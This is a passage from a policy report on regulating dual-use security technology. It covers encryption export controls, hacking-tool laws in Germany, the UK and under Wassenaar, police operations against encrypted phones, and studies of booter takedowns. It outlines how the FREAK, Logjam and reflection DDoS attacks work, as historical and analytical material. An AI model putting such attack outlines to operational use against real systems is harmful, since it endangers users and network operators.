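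Key recovery also hurt American companies. The President's Export Council subcommittee reported that foreign governments and local security firms were telling customers that all American products contained a back door for the US government. Most did not, but the American rules made the claim easy to believe.

As a graduate student at Berkeley, Daniel Bernstein wrote an encryption program and wanted to publish it with a paper explaining it. The government told him he would need a licence. He sued in 1995, arguing that a computer program is a form of speech and that the licence amounted to censorship. In 1999 a panel of the Ninth Circuit agreed with much of his argument. The court withdrew the opinion so that a larger group of judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed the rules before those judges ruled. The case added to the pressure for change but did not settle whether the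 Constitution protects encryption software.

The rules could easily stop Bernstein because he wanted to publish under his own name and discuss his work with colleagues abroad. Someone who wanted encryption for a crime could use one of the foreign programs without dealing with a licensing office.

The Commerce Department issued much looser rules on 14 January 2000, which the computer industry saw as a victory, according to Diffie and Landau. Companies could sell most strong encryption abroad without applying for individual licences, though not to countries under American embargo. The *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) lists two kinds of product that still needed a licence: tools for breaking encryption and products that let customers plug in their own encryption. Governments later extended export controls to software for breaking into computers.

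In a later chapter, *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th and the 21st Centuries* (2007), Diffie and Landau say that the faults of the encryption rules were typical of export law. They want a system that gives more weight to international commerce and moves much of the burden off exporters.

### FREAK and Logjam

The relaxation did not remove the weak encryption that companies had already built into their products. Web browsers and servers protect their connections with a protocol called Transport Layer Security. Its first version, published in 1999, included several options weakened to comply with the American rules. The next version dropped them, but widely used software kept supporting them, as Beurdouche, Bhargavan and colleagues (2017) explain in *A Messy State of the Union*.

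This seemed harmless for years. A browser and a server begin each connection by agreeing on an encryption method, and they are supposed to choose the strongest that both support. A modern browser would never ask for an export-grade key. In March 2015, researchers announced an attack called FREAK that got around this. The attacker must control some point between the browser and the server, such as a Wi-Fi router in a café. The attack then works as follows:

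1. The browser asks the server for a connection with ordinary, strong encryption.
2. The attacker intercepts the request and changes it to ask for export-grade encryption.
3. A server that still supports the old option replies with a temporary 512-bit key for a method called RSA.
4. The browser should reject this key because it did not ask for one. Because of a bug, many browsers accepted it.
5. The attacker works out the secret part of the key and uses it to read or change everything that passes between the two.

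The fault in the fourth step was in the browser's software. The CERT Coordination Center's *SSL/TLS implementations accept export-grade RSA keys (FREAK attack)* (2015) describes the software as accepting weak keys it had not requested. Beurdouche and colleagues found the fault by sending TLS software messages in the wrong order and checking whether the software rejected them.

A 512-bit RSA key is much weaker than its length suggests, because an attacker can break it by finding the two prime numbers multiplied to make it instead of trying every value. In 2015 this took several hours on ordinary computers. Servers often kept the same temporary key until they restarted, so one calculation could open many connections.

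Researchers announced the Logjam attack later in 2015. It targets a different way of agreeing on a key, called Diffie-Hellman after Diffie and Martin Hellman, one of the Stanford researchers. The browser and server share a large prime number p and a number g. The browser picks a secret number a and sends the remainder when gᵃ is divided by p. The server picks a secret number b and sends the remainder when gᵇ is divided by p. Each raises the number it received to the power of its own secret and divides by p again. Both get the same remainder, which is also the remainder when gᵃᵇ is divided by p.

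For example, p could be 23 and g could be 5. If a is 4, the browser sends 4, the remainder when 5⁴ (625) is divided by 23. If b is 3, the server sends 10, the remainder when 5³ (125) is divided by 23. The browser then calculates 10⁴ and the server 4³, and both get a remainder of 18 after dividing by 23. An eavesdropper sees 23, 5, 4 and 10, but needs a or b to get 18. Finding a or b is easy with numbers this small and extremely hard with very large ones.

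The export rules limited the prime p to 512 bits. Adrian, Bhargavan and colleagues, in *Imperfect Forward Secrecy*, showed that most of the computation needed to break a connection depends only on p. After a week of calculations for one prime, they needed only about a minute to recover the secret for any connection that used it. Of the servers that supported the export option, 82 per cent used the same prime, which came with Apache, a popular web server program. Apache's developers had introduced that prime in 2005, five years after the rules requiring such small primes ended.

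Logjam exploited a flaw in the protocol rather than a browser bug. The server signs its reply to prove that the reply is genuine, but the signature does not cover the server's choice of encryption method. An attacker could ask the server for an export-grade connection and pass the reply to the browser as if it came from an ordinary connection. The browser's only defence was to refuse short primes, and at the time most popular browsers accepted 512-bit ones.

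The researchers scanned the web to see how many servers still supported the old options. The first three rows of the table come from Durumeric, Adrian and colleagues (2015).

| Attack and group of servers | Share at risk in March 2015 | Share in a later scan |
|---|---|---|
| FREAK, servers with certificates that browsers trust | 36.7% | 6.5% |
| FREAK, all servers that use encrypted web connections | 26.3% | 11.8% |
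| FREAK, such servers at the million most popular domains | 9.6% | 8.5% |
| Logjam, encrypted sites among the million most popular domains | 8.4% | not available |

About 45,000 sites were at risk from Logjam. Those still at risk from FREAK on 10 March included the sites of the US Senate, the Securities and Exchange Commission and the federal government's jobs board. The NSA's website had also been at risk.

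These figures measure exposure to the attacks rather than actual theft. An attacker needed access to the network, and FREAK also required the visitor to have a faulty browser. Fifteen years after the rules were relaxed, the attacks still put people who had done nothing wrong at risk, many of them Americans, whose security the export controls were never meant to weaken. *A Retrospective on the Use of Export Cryptography* (Adrian, 2016) concludes that the rules weakened the design of protocols so much that they now directly harm users of modern cryptography.

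Programmers share the blame, because they could have deleted the weak options at any time after 2000, and the people who maintain TLS had told them to. But software makers are reluctant to remove old options, since doing so may cut off customers with old equipment. So when a government requires a weakness in a widely used product, some of it will probably remain after the requirement ends. The burden on legitimate users, L, kept growing after the controls had stopped producing any benefit.

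### Police and encrypted phone networks

Police have since found other ways to read the messages of determined offenders. EncroChat sold modified phones with encrypted messaging, and many of its customers were involved in organised crime. In 2020 French police, working with Dutch colleagues, planted software on the phones and copied the messages. The strength of the encryption made no difference, because a phone has to hold a readable copy of a message to display it.

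The FBI secretly controlled ANOM, a service that sold phones to criminals through other criminals, and Australian police helped run the operation. Investigators received a copy of every message. The agencies revealed the operation in June 2021, when police in many countries made hundreds of arrests.

Displacement helped the police here, because when they shut one network, some of its customers bought phones from ANOM, a supplier the FBI was running. Export controls were based on the assumption that an offender who could not get an American product would make do with a weaker one. These criminals instead found another supplier, as Brokat's customers had.

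The approach also harms lawful users much less than weakening everyone's software. Few people with nothing to hide would buy a specialised phone from a drug dealer's associate. EncroChat is a harder case, because police collected its users' messages in bulk and some of those users may have been innocent. Defendants in several countries challenged the evidence. Such operations are also slow and expensive, and they work only while criminals use their own separate services. After ANOM, a cautious drug dealer may prefer an ordinary messaging app, where he is one of a great many users and the police have no special reason to look.

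### Apple's withdrawal of a security feature in the UK

The UK government has tried to preserve its access to data in an ordinary product, Apple's iCloud. Apple normally holds the keys to the data customers store there, so it can hand over photographs or phone backups when it receives a lawful request. Advanced Data Protection, an optional setting, keeps the keys for most of this data only on the customer's own devices, so Apple cannot read that data even if a court orders it to.

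In February 2025 the Washington Post reported that the UK had demanded access to such data for users anywhere in the world. Apple stopped offering the setting to new British users on 24 February, according to *About our challenge against the UK's secret powers* by Privacy International, a campaign group that is one of the claimants against the government. The Jerusalem Post's *UK tribunal confirms government order demanding access to Apple data* reports that Britain dropped the order after months of negotiations with the Trump administration and issued a second one that covered only Apple's British customers.

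The government refused to say whether either order existed. On 19 November 2026 the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, in *Apple Inc -v- Home Secretary and others* (2026), confirmed that the government had given Apple a technical capability notice, which requires a company to keep the ability to help investigators. The tribunal did not rule on whether the notice is lawful, and the notice's contents remain secret.

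The change affects ten kinds of data, including backups, photographs, notes and voice memos, according to Apple. Health records, saved passwords, iMessage and FaceTime keep their end-to-end encryption, so only users hold the keys. Apple says it has never built a back door and never will. It avoided building one by withdrawing the feature, but British customers who would have used the feature now have weaker protection against both hackers and the police.

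The British government's case for the notice resembles the best argument for the export controls. Its spokesperson said that Apple had lawfully helped the police for years and that the notice "simply requires that they maintain the ability to do so". Martin (2026), in *UK court confirms British government served Apple with secret encryption notice*, recalls that in 2018 officials of GCHQ, Britain's signals intelligence agency, argued that criminals would not simply switch services if they learned that the authorities had access. This is probably true of many criminals, given how rarely American wiretaps encountered encryption when it was free for anyone to use.

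It is less clearly true of the people this notice affects. The setting was optional and most iCloud customers had never turned it on, so the police could already get their data. The customers who lost something are those who would have looked for stronger protection, and they are more likely than others to look for it elsewhere. When Schneier published the 2016 survey, in Schneier on Security's *International Encryption Product Survey Finds 546 Non-US Products from 54 Countries*, he similarly expected American restrictions to push criminals and terrorists to foreign products, so that innocent people who knew of no alternative would suffer most.

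However, changing a setting takes a minute, while finding, paying for and trusting another backup service takes longer, so some offenders will not switch. The notice may also matter more in the future, because if Apple made the stronger protection the default for everyone, the government would lose access to the data of people who had never chosen to turn it on. Neither side has published figures on how many investigations have used iCloud data or how many the setting has blocked.

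On 21 November 2026, new users in the UK still could not turn the feature on, according to *UK secrecy over the Apple technical capability notice* (2026). Existing users must eventually turn it off themselves to keep using iCloud, because Apple cannot do so for them, but the company had not set a deadline. The tribunal should hear the main case in the first half of 2027. Apple disputes that the law lets the government regulate the security features Apple offers, and argues that the notice may interfere with its customers' human rights more than the aim requires.

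## Export licences and possession offences for hacking tools

The encryption that American companies could not freely export was mostly useful to people protecting their own data. Governments have also tried to control programs that break into computers, using both export licences and criminal penalties. Defenders need many of the same programs as attackers, although such programs look like a better target for control than encryption.

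### Why testers and attackers need the same tools

A company can hire a firm to run a penetration test, which checks whether intruders could get into its network. The firm's staff look for weaknesses, break in if they can, and report what they find so that the company can fix it.

Security testers use the same tools as intruders. Nmap, a free program, shows which computers are connected to a network and what services they offer. A network manager runs it to find forgotten machines. Hackers often run it before an attack, as a Berlin professor told Germany's constitutional court (Bundesverfassungsgericht, *2 BvR 2233/07*, 2009). Testers also need lists of common passwords to check whether employees have chosen ones such as "Pizza123", as Partei des Fortschritts (2024), a small German party, points out.

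An exploit is a program that uses a software flaw to make a computer do something its owner did not allow. Thieves use exploits to break in, but researchers also write them to show that a flaw is real, because system owners routinely want proof before they act, according to The Record's *UK plans for cybercrime law reform would protect almost no one*.

A security test differs from a crime because the system's owner has permitted it, and that permission can't be seen in the program. A law that restricts a tool regardless of its purpose therefore covers testers as well as criminals. The law can leave testers out by specifying a criminal purpose, but the police then need evidence of what someone meant to do.

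### The Wassenaar definition

The Wassenaar Arrangement is an agreement among about forty states to control exports of weapons and dual-use goods. The members agree on common lists, and each state writes its own licensing rules. In December 2013, after proposals from France and the United Kingdom, the members expanded the lists to include software for breaking into computers. Campaign groups had complained that repressive governments were using such software to spy on dissidents and reporters (Covington, *Wassenaar cyber-surveillance controls and US exceptionalism*, 2018).

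The drafters had particular companies in mind. Just Security names FinFisher, a product its makers marketed to secret police agencies. It got onto a target's computer by exploiting weaknesses in how programs update themselves.

The members defined "intrusion software" as software "specially designed or modified to avoid detection by 'monitoring tools'", such as antivirus programs, or to defeat a device's protections. The software must also extract or change data, or change how a program normally runs so that the program carries out instructions from outside.

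The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Information Security Controls* (2021) summarises the list as covering the platforms that command and deliver intrusion software, and the technology (technical know-how) for developing it. The drafters left intrusion software itself off the list, hoping to control spyware companies' large systems without restricting individual exploits. Access Now, a digital rights group, says people misunderstood the rules partly because the definition of intrusion software was separate from the list of controlled items.

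The know-how control is the part that caught ordinary research. Suppose that a researcher in Boston finds a flaw in a phone made by a Finnish company:

1. She writes a short exploit that gets past the phone's protections and makes it run her code. The exploit meets the definition of intrusion software.
2. The exploit is not itself a controlled item, so she can send it to Finland.
3. The company's engineers also want to know how she built it, so that they can close the hole properly. Her explanation is arguably technology for developing intrusion software, which is a controlled item.
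4. Emailing the explanation to Finland is an export, so she needs a licence. American law can also treat telling a foreign colleague in the same office as an export.

A researcher who posted her explanation of a flaw on a public website would probably need no licence, because American export rules generally exclude published information (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Releases Interim Final Rule on Export Controls for Cybersecurity Items*). Criminals could then read it at the same time as the manufacturer. A researcher who wanted to act responsibly therefore faced more paperwork than one who did not care.

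Sergey Bratus, a computer scientist, thinks better drafting of the same kind could not have solved this. In *The Wassenaar Arrangement's intent fallacy* (2015), he argues that the drafters tried to describe a technical capability without reference to anyone's intent, which is normal in export control but fails for software. A missile part has few uses outside missiles, whereas attackers, testers and researchers all get programs to run instructions from outside.

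### The American rules of 2015 and 2021

The Bureau of Industry and Security (2015), which issues export licences for the US Commerce Department, published a draft rule that May to put the 2013 agreement into American law. Sellers would have needed a licence to send the controlled items to any country except Canada. The bureau asked companies how many more applications they would have to make and whether the rule would harm legitimate research.

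Security professionals in many countries responded with loud protest, according to *Updating the Wassenaar Debate Once Again* (2019). Some of the critics wanted controls on spyware. In joint comments, the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, and its co-signatories described extensive evidence that spyware exports had contributed to human rights abuses (EFF, 2015). They objected that the draft also covered important tools for research and testing, and recommended ways to narrow it.

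The bureau did not adopt the draft, and the United States asked the other Wassenaar members to change the text. The members narrowed the wording from operating and communicating with intrusion software to "command and control", a phrase that appears in later Wassenaar slides. In December 2017 they also exempted know-how shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. The Boston researcher could then explain her exploit to the Finnish company without a licence. The exemptions did not cover the platforms, so a firm selling penetration-testing software abroad still had to check whether its product was on the list.

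The United States issued its rule in October 2021, almost eight years after the agreement, and it took effect on 7 March 2022. The rule created a licence exception called Authorized Cybersecurity Exports, which lets companies ship controlled items to most destinations without applying for a licence. The exception is not available for some government customers. It also does not apply if the exporter knows, or has reason to know, that someone will use the item on a computer without its owner's permission. This last condition takes account of the item's purpose, which the original control did not.

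Lawyers disagree about how much the exception helps. Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Export controls on cybersecurity items revised* emphasises that the exception covers most destinations. DLA Piper's *BIS Interim Final Rule* (2021) calls it highly fact-specific and useful for only a narrow subset of exports. Both can be right, because even when a destination is covered, the seller must work out whether each buyer counts as a government and what the buyer will do with the product. A large security company can pay someone to do this for every sale, but a two-person firm may decide not to sell abroad.

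### Whether licences changed the spyware trade

Spyware companies are easier to regulate than most of the offenders in this report because they have offices, employees and government customers who expect a contract. A licence requirement can bind them, but it stops a sale only if the licensing government wants to stop it.

Italy had given Hacking Team, a Milan company, a general authorisation to export its spyware. In 2015 intruders leaked internal documents showing sales to countries including Ethiopia and Sudan, and the Italian government withdrew the authorisation the next year. Israel applies the Wassenaar lists, though it is not a member. Its defence ministry licensed NSO Group's exports of Pegasus, spyware that researchers later found on the phones of journalists and activists. In these cases the problems came largely from customers that a licensing authority had approved.

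In 2023, Munich prosecutors charged four former managers of the FinFisher group with selling spyware to Turkey without an export licence. They alleged that the group had disguised the sale by routing the contract through a Bulgarian company. FinFisher had become insolvent the year before. The case shows that a licence rule can expose a company to punishment, but also that a company with subsidiaries abroad can try to get around the rule.

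In November 2021 the US Commerce Department added NSO to its Entity List, which meant American suppliers needed a licence to sell it technology, and the department would normally refuse one. This used an infrastructure rule against a company whose own government had approved its exports. NSO ran into serious financial trouble, though bad publicity and lawsuits from Apple and WhatsApp make it hard to say how much the listing contributed. The company survived, and an American investment group took control of it in 2025.

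Licensing decisions are mostly confidential, so outsiders cannot count the sales that governments refused. The public cases suggest that licensing made the trade more awkward and occasionally punishable, but they do not show that the trade shrank.

### Germany's section 202c

Export licences apply at the border, but Germany and the United Kingdom also have criminal offences for making or obtaining hacking tools within the country. These offences follow the Council of Europe's 2001 convention on cybercrime, under which states should punish people who make, sell or obtain programs designed mainly for computer crime, if they intend the programs to be used that way. The convention exempts authorised testing.

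Section 202c of the German criminal code took effect in August 2007. It applies to anyone who prepares to spy on or intercept data by making, obtaining, selling or distributing passwords or (in translation) "computer programs whose purpose is the commission of such an offence". The maximum sentence was originally one year in prison, and is two years in the version that Partei des Fortschritts quotes.

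The difficulty is the word "purpose". Stuckenberg, an expert witness at the 2007 parliamentary hearing, warned that people can use even harmless everyday programs for these offences, so a program's suitability for crime must not be enough to bring it under the offence. The upper house of parliament also worried that the wording was too broad. The government kept the wording, arguing that it did not cover tools that become criminal only through their use.

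Three people then challenged the section in the constitutional court. One ran penetration tests for a security company and sometimes obtained malicious software from anonymous hacker forums. The second, the Berlin professor, gave his students tools such as nmap and assumed that a few would misuse them, as some already had. The third used nmap on his own Linux computer and feared that installing it was a crime.

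In May 2009 the Bundesverfassungsgericht declined to hear the complaints, on the grounds that section 202c did not apply to any of the three. Its reasons narrowed the offence in two ways:

- **The program.** Its developer must have written or modified it with the intention that someone use it for crime, and that intention must be visible, for example in the program's design or in how the developer advertises it. Being suitable for crime, or even especially suitable, is not enough.
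- **The person.** The defendant must be preparing a computer crime, or at least expect one and accept it. A tester may obtain genuinely malicious software from a dubious forum if the owner of the computer has agreed to the test.

This reading protects the professor even though he knew that some students had misused the tools. It also weakens the claim by Partei des Fortschritts that a tester's password list is technically illegal. The court did not examine section 202c's password provision, but that provision also requires that the person be preparing a crime.

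The Chaos Computer Club, a German hackers' association, told the court that section 202c would not noticeably restrict criminals, who could get tools online and from abroad. The encryption surveys of the 1990s had similarly found that encryption products were available from abroad. The club still wants parliament to abolish the section, according to heise online's *CCC*.

### Section 3A of the UK Computer Misuse Act

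Parliament passed the British equivalent in November 2006. As *Computer misuse offences*, the current text, sets out, a person commits an offence by:

- making, adapting, supplying or offering a tool and intending that someone use it for a computer crime
- supplying or offering a tool and believing that someone is likely to use it that way
- obtaining a tool to commit such a crime, or to supply it for one

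In 2015, Parliament extended the offence of obtaining a tool. Before that, prosecutors had to show that the person meant to supply it to others, according to the official notes on Section 42 of the Serious Crime Act. The maximum sentence is two years.

The offence based on belief is the one that worried security companies, because anyone who publishes a popular hacking tool can be nearly certain that somebody will misuse it. Virus Bulletin's *Guidelines issued for UK hacker tool ban* (2008) reports that the government issued guidelines on how to apply the law after the industry lobbied it.

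The Crown Prosecution Service's *Computer Misuse Act*, the current guidance for prosecutors in England and Wales, states that "possession alone is not an offence" and that suspicion of misuse is not belief. Prosecutors should ask whether someone developed the tool solely for computer crime, whether many people use it legitimately and whether legitimate sellers stock it. The notes to the *Police and Justice Act 2006* add that a prosecutor who charges someone over a batch of tools must prove the case for particular tools in it. Believing that some fraction of downloads will be used for crime therefore does not seem to be enough for a conviction.

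One part of the guidance could still discourage publication. It tells prosecutors to consider whether the supplier sent the tool to a vetted list of security professionals or posted it openly. Much of the security community shares tools by posting them openly, and a student without contacts has no other way to get them.

### Evidence that the laws discourage research

Most of the evidence comes from people who want the laws changed. The Gesellschaft für Informatik, Germany's main professional society for computer science, has opposed section 202c since 2007. It ran three workshops in May and June 2026 with researchers, carmakers and campaign groups. In the resulting report, *Reform des Computerstrafrechts*, Petersen, Dönnebrink and colleagues (2026) write that volunteers who find a flaw often avoid telling the company for fear of prosecution. They go instead to the Chaos Computer Club or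 the federal cybersecurity agency, the BSI, which then receive more reports than they can easily handle. Because the workshops were held with critics of the law, they can explain this fear but cannot show how common it is.

The report's main example is a programmer who was convicted after finding a serious hole in software from the company Modern Solution. Petersen and colleagues attribute the conviction to section 202c, the tool offence, but heise online reports that it was under section 202a, which punishes bypassing security to access data without permission. Abolishing the tool offence would therefore not have helped him. Section 202a does not require an intention to do damage, so a researcher who reports a flaw may be admitting to a crime.

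Researchers can avoid that risk by asking permission first, but few companies give it. Petersen and colleagues cite a study in which more than half of the product owners contacted did not reply. When an independent researcher in the EU tried something similar, 15 per cent replied. Only about 13 per cent of the owners asked allowed testing without restrictive conditions, and some took months to answer. This is better evidence than the workshops because it records what companies did.

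Regulations require carmakers to test their vehicles, but a car contains components from many suppliers, each of which may have to agree to the tests. The carmakers' trade association argues that the testers they hire risk prosecution (VDA's *Anpassung des Strafrechts bzgl. der Durchführung von Cybersecuritytests* (2026)). Changing the criminal law would also spare the association's members from having to ask suppliers for permission.

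Simon Whittaker, a security consultant in Belfast, told Computer Weekly that police came to his door after someone wrongly linked his research to the worldwide WannaCry cyberattack of 2017. Industry bodies told The Record that some UK firms send sensitive research through countries with clearer laws. They listed Germany among the less restrictive countries, although German researchers make very similar complaints about their own law. That suggests some of researchers' fear comes from not knowing how prosecutors will behave, an uncertainty they notice most in their own country.

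### The state of reform in 2026

Germany's justice ministry drafted a bill in 2024 to separate security research from crime (BMJ 2024). It would have exempted research from section 202a but left section 202c alone, because the minister, Marco Buschmann, thought ethical hackers would lack the intent it requires. The Gesellschaft für Informatik (2024) welcomed the bill but complained that it did not explain how researchers should prove their good intentions, especially before they had tested anything.

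The bill never became law. The present coalition has also promised legal certainty for researchers, and the head of the BSI, Claudia Plattner, says people who report flaws deserve thanks, not prosecution. Heise online's *Hacker Paragraph* reports that the justice ministry gave no timetable. In August 2026, Petersen and colleagues were still asking for a change.

The British government announced reform in May 2026. People briefed on the plans told The Record that the new legal defence would cover only scanning of systems connected to the internet. A researcher who found a weakness would have to stop without checking whether it was real. Only British nationals with a particular accreditation, held by about 300 of the nearly 70,000 people in the industry, could use the defence. They would also have to carry out the tests personally, and the plans left unclear whether a test by an AI agent would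 count. The government calls the proposal a balance between research and national security and says it is still refining the plans.

None of this seems to change section 3A. The debate is about unauthorised access, as it was in February 2026, when opposition MPs proposed reviewing whether researchers need a defence (TheyWorkForYou's *New Clause 18* (2026)).

### The case for tool offences

Attacks can do great damage before the police identify anyone. Two young men received five and a half years each in July 2026 for hacking Transport for London in 2024. The attack cost the organisation an estimated £39 million in damage and lost income, and the investigation took nearly two years. A tool offence lets police charge someone who writes or sells malicious software before a customer uses it. The German government made this argument when it proposed section 202c, noting that people could download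 hacking tools anonymously and use them with little skill.

The convictions the Crown Prosecution Service lists support this less well than one might expect. Lewys Martin pleaded guilty under section 3A, but also to attacks on the websites of Kent Police and the universities of Oxford and Cambridge, so the tool charge came after the harm. A teenager named Mudd is closer to the kind of toolmaker the law was meant for. He sold a program for flooding websites with traffic, and he and his customers carried out 1.7 million attacks. Prosecutors charged him under the sections on unauthorised access and impairment, the second of which carries up to ten years. He received 21 months for those offences and for concealing the proceeds.

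American prosecutors have convicted toolmakers without an equivalent of section 3A. Taylor Huddleston wrote NanoCore, a program for controlling other people's computers, and sold it on a forum popular with hackers. He pleaded guilty to aiding and abetting intrusions and was sentenced to 33 months in prison in 2018. Unlike section 3A, that charge can be used only after a customer has broken into a computer.

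British police now want a different power, the cybercrime risk order, which would let courts restrict what a suspect does during an investigation, with prison for breaking the conditions. *Police Chiefs Cite TfL Hack in Push for Cybercrime Risk Orders* (Poireault, 2026) reports that Paul Foster of the National Crime Agency said an order could have led to an earlier arrest in the Transport for London case. Adam Pilton, a consultant, doubted that officers could supervise such skilled suspects. Even so, an order would not restrict other security testers, because it names one suspect. Ministers expect to introduce the orders in late 2027 or early 2028.

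### Which design burdens legitimate users most

| Design | What the authorities must establish | Main cost to legitimate users | Likely effect on determined offenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Licences on sellers | What the product is, who is buying it and where | Paperwork, mostly for small firms and cross-border work | Stops sales that the licensing government opposes |
| Ban on possession | That the person has the tool | Loss of tools that testers use every day | Small, because they can download copies from abroad |
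| Offence based on intent | What the person meant to do | Fear of an investigation, and the trouble of proving good faith | Adds a charge once police have found them |

A ban on possession would fall hardest on legitimate users. Suppose 10,000 people have a copy of an exploit program and 200 of them plan to use it for crime. If the police found it on someone's laptop, there would be a 2 per cent chance that the person planned to commit a crime with it. A ban would force the other 9,800 to give up the tool or break the law, and most of them would give it up. Neither Germany nor the United Kingdom bans possession outright, though many German testers feared in 2007 that their country had.

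The burden would also extend beyond the testers. In the expression for a rule's net effect, L is what legitimate users lose, and the harm from determined offenders is separate. With hacking tools, legitimate users' losses can add to that harm, because when testers find fewer security holes, more remain for criminals. A badly drawn rule can therefore increase the harm it was meant to reduce.

Offences based on intent avoid most of this, because a tester who has permission is not preparing a crime. But even researchers who would be acquitted still risk a house search, the loss of their computers and a trial, according to heise online's *Civil society exerts pressure to curb hacking penalties*. AG Kritis, a group of experts on critical infrastructure, suggests adding a requirement of intent to cause harm to the German offences, so that prosecutors would have to look for it before bringing charges.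 The British government fears that a broad defence would give criminals an excuse, but The Record's industry sources say that no country with more permissive laws has reported difficulty prosecuting them.

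## Taking down attack services and pirated security tools

Mudd, the teenager whose customers attacked websites, ran a booter, a website that rents out denial-of-service attacks. These attacks send a target so much traffic that it stops responding. A month's access typically costs $10 to $20, and the customer needs no technical skill. Most customers are gamers trying to knock an opponent offline, and some are teenagers disrupting online exams at school. Many booters claim to offer stress tests for people checking their own servers.

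Buying or selling these attacks is illegal in most countries, so a restriction on use already exists. Police have tried to make it work by arresting people, seizing websites and advertising the law to would-be customers. Researchers can count the attacks, so they can compare the results of these methods.

### How researchers count the attacks

Booters often use a method called reflection:

1. The booter sends a small request to a badly configured computer, forging the return address so that the request seems to come from the victim.
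2. That computer sends a much larger reply to the victim.
3. The booter does this with many computers at once, and the replies clog the victim's connection.

Researchers at Cambridge run computers that look badly configured. When a booter tries to use them, the computers record the victim's address without passing on the flood of traffic.

The records identify the victims of attacks but not who ordered them. Researchers often use the victim's country as a stand-in for the attacker's, since online games tend to match players from the same country. This is only roughly accurate. In data from one booter, 48 per cent of attacks on Dutch targets came from the Netherlands (Moneva and Leukfeldt, 2023, *The effect of online ad campaigns on DDoS-attacks*).

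### Arrests, sentences and takedowns from 2016 to 2018

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, modelled weekly reflection attacks from June 2016 to April 2019. They also collected the running totals that many booters publish to impress customers. Their model predicts the number of attacks from the long-term trend and the time of year, then estimates how far the real number fell short after an event:

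log(expected attacks) = trend + season + β × I

I is 1 during the weeks when the event seems to have had an effect and 0 otherwise. The percentage change is e^β − 1. For the FBI's operation in December 2018, β was −0.393, a fall of 32 per cent.

Five events preceded statistically significant falls:

| Event | Change in attacks | Duration |
|---|---|---|
| The hacking forum HackForums closes its booter section, October 2016 | −30% | 13 weeks |
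| A court sentences a man linked to the booter vDOS, December 2017 | −24% | 3 weeks |
| Police seize the booter Webstresser and arrest its alleged administrators, April 2018 | −21% | 3 weeks |
| A court sentences an author of Mirai, software that hijacks devices for attacks, October 2018 | −40% | 8 weeks |
| The FBI seizes 15 booter domain names and arrests three operators, December 2018 | −32% | 10 weeks |

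The largest fall followed a court sentence, but other sentences, including Mudd's in April 2017, had no measurable effect. Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2021), in *Influence, infrastructure, and recentering cybercrime policing*, found no discussion of sentences in the booter chat channels they studied. They think other disruptions explain the two falls, such as large booters closing temporarily for unrelated reasons. That is plausible, and some of the falls after takedowns may have had other causes too. The researchers looked for unusual dips and then for events that matched them, and there was so much police activity that they could often find one.

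Arrests alone did little. Of the 45 arrests in the 2021 study, made in five campaigns, 38 were followed by no significant change in attacks. Most of the 38 seem to be the 34 arrests that police in several countries made in December 2016, when attacks were already low because HackForums had closed its booter section. Any further effect would have been hard to detect.

After an FBI agent phoned the owner of HackForums to warn of legal consequences, the owner removed the section where booters advertised and banned their advertisements. Nobody had to find the customers or shut down a booter. A replacement forum attracted almost 800 members but closed in 2018, and later attempts failed. Booters now recruit mostly through small, scattered chat channels.

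The FBI's operation of December 2018 immediately took seven booters offline, including two of the three largest. The remaining one then gained about 60 per cent of the recovering market. Growth resumed in March, when one of the closed booters returned under a similar name. *DDoS Hide & Seek* (Kopp, Wichtlhuber and colleagues, 2019) found that another seized booter was among the million most popular websites within three days, using a domain name its operator had registered six months earlier.

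APNIC's *DDoS hide and seek* (2020), a summary of that study, concludes that seizing the websites did not help victims, because the badly configured computers probably stayed online. Collier and colleagues disagree, saying that Kopp's team also found a fall, though a smaller one, possibly because it modelled only four months and could not remove seasonal patterns. But Collier and colleagues' own ten-week figure covers only reflection attacks. The totals that booters publish kept growing from March 2019, and they believe operators were moving to networks of hijacked devices, which send traffic directly to the victim.

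Takedowns can also provoke retaliation. After Dutch police led the takedown of Webstresser, attacks on the Netherlands rose by 146 per cent for four weeks.

### The takedowns of 2022 and 2023

On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domain names belonging to 48 booters, about half of those then operating. It seized 13 more on 5 May 2023. In *Assessing the Aftermath*, Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) measured what happened using four sets of attack records from July 2021 to June 2023. Two came from decoy computers, one from the security company Netscout and one from the booters themselves. The researchers also hosted the police notice that replaced the seized sites, so they could log everyone who tried to visit.

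Of the 48 booters seized in December, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. The new sites had nearly the same names but received 80 to 90 per cent less traffic. Even so, the number of attacks recovered within about six weeks.

The table shows the falls after the first seizures. The percentages are calculated from Vu and colleagues' published coefficients using the formula above. The last column gives the change around Christmas 2021, when there was no comparable takedown.

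| Source | Weekly attacks before and after | Modelled change, December 2022 | Modelled change, Christmas 2021 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cambridge decoys | 45,000 to 25,000 | −39% | −37% |
| AmpPot decoys | 80,000 to 40,000 | −43% | Not significant |
| Netscout, attacks of the type booters favour | 100,000 to 70,000 | −16% | −18% |
| Netscout, other attacks | 300,000 to 240,000 | Not significant | −20% |
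| Booters' own totals | 55 million to 45 million | −13% | Not significant |

Vu and colleagues put the fall at 20 to 40 per cent, but they treat this as an upper limit because attacks often drop around Christmas anyway. In two of the five rows, the fall was about the same as in the previous year, when there was no takedown. The evidence for an effect is that 2022 was the only year in which all four sources showed a significant fall. The booters' totals are more than a hundred times higher than anyone else's count, so they are useful only for the trend.

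The May seizures had no significant effect in any of the four sources. All 11 booters affected returned, half of them within 42 hours, and nine had already had domains seized in December. Operators had also begun moving away from domain names registered in the United States, where a court order is enough to seize them. These made up 88 per cent of the seized names in December but only 69 per cent in May.

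Customers had many alternatives. The two largest booters, which claimed more than half of all attacks, survived both rounds of takedowns. About a quarter of visitors to seized sites tried more than one of them, so many already knew several booters. Most of the recovery came from small new services.

Even a six-week fall in attacks spares people harm. If the December seizures caused the whole drop in the Cambridge records, they prevented about 120,000 recorded attacks, minus any that customers only postponed. Shutting down booters also barely affects lawful users, because a company that wants to test its own website can hire a legitimate tester.

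### Police advertisements for people searching for booters

A British advertising campaign seems to have had a longer effect than any of these takedowns. From late December 2017 to June 2018, the National Crime Agency (NCA) bought Google ads that appeared when people aged 16 to 24 in the UK searched for booters. The ads warned that the attacks were illegal, but users could still buy one.

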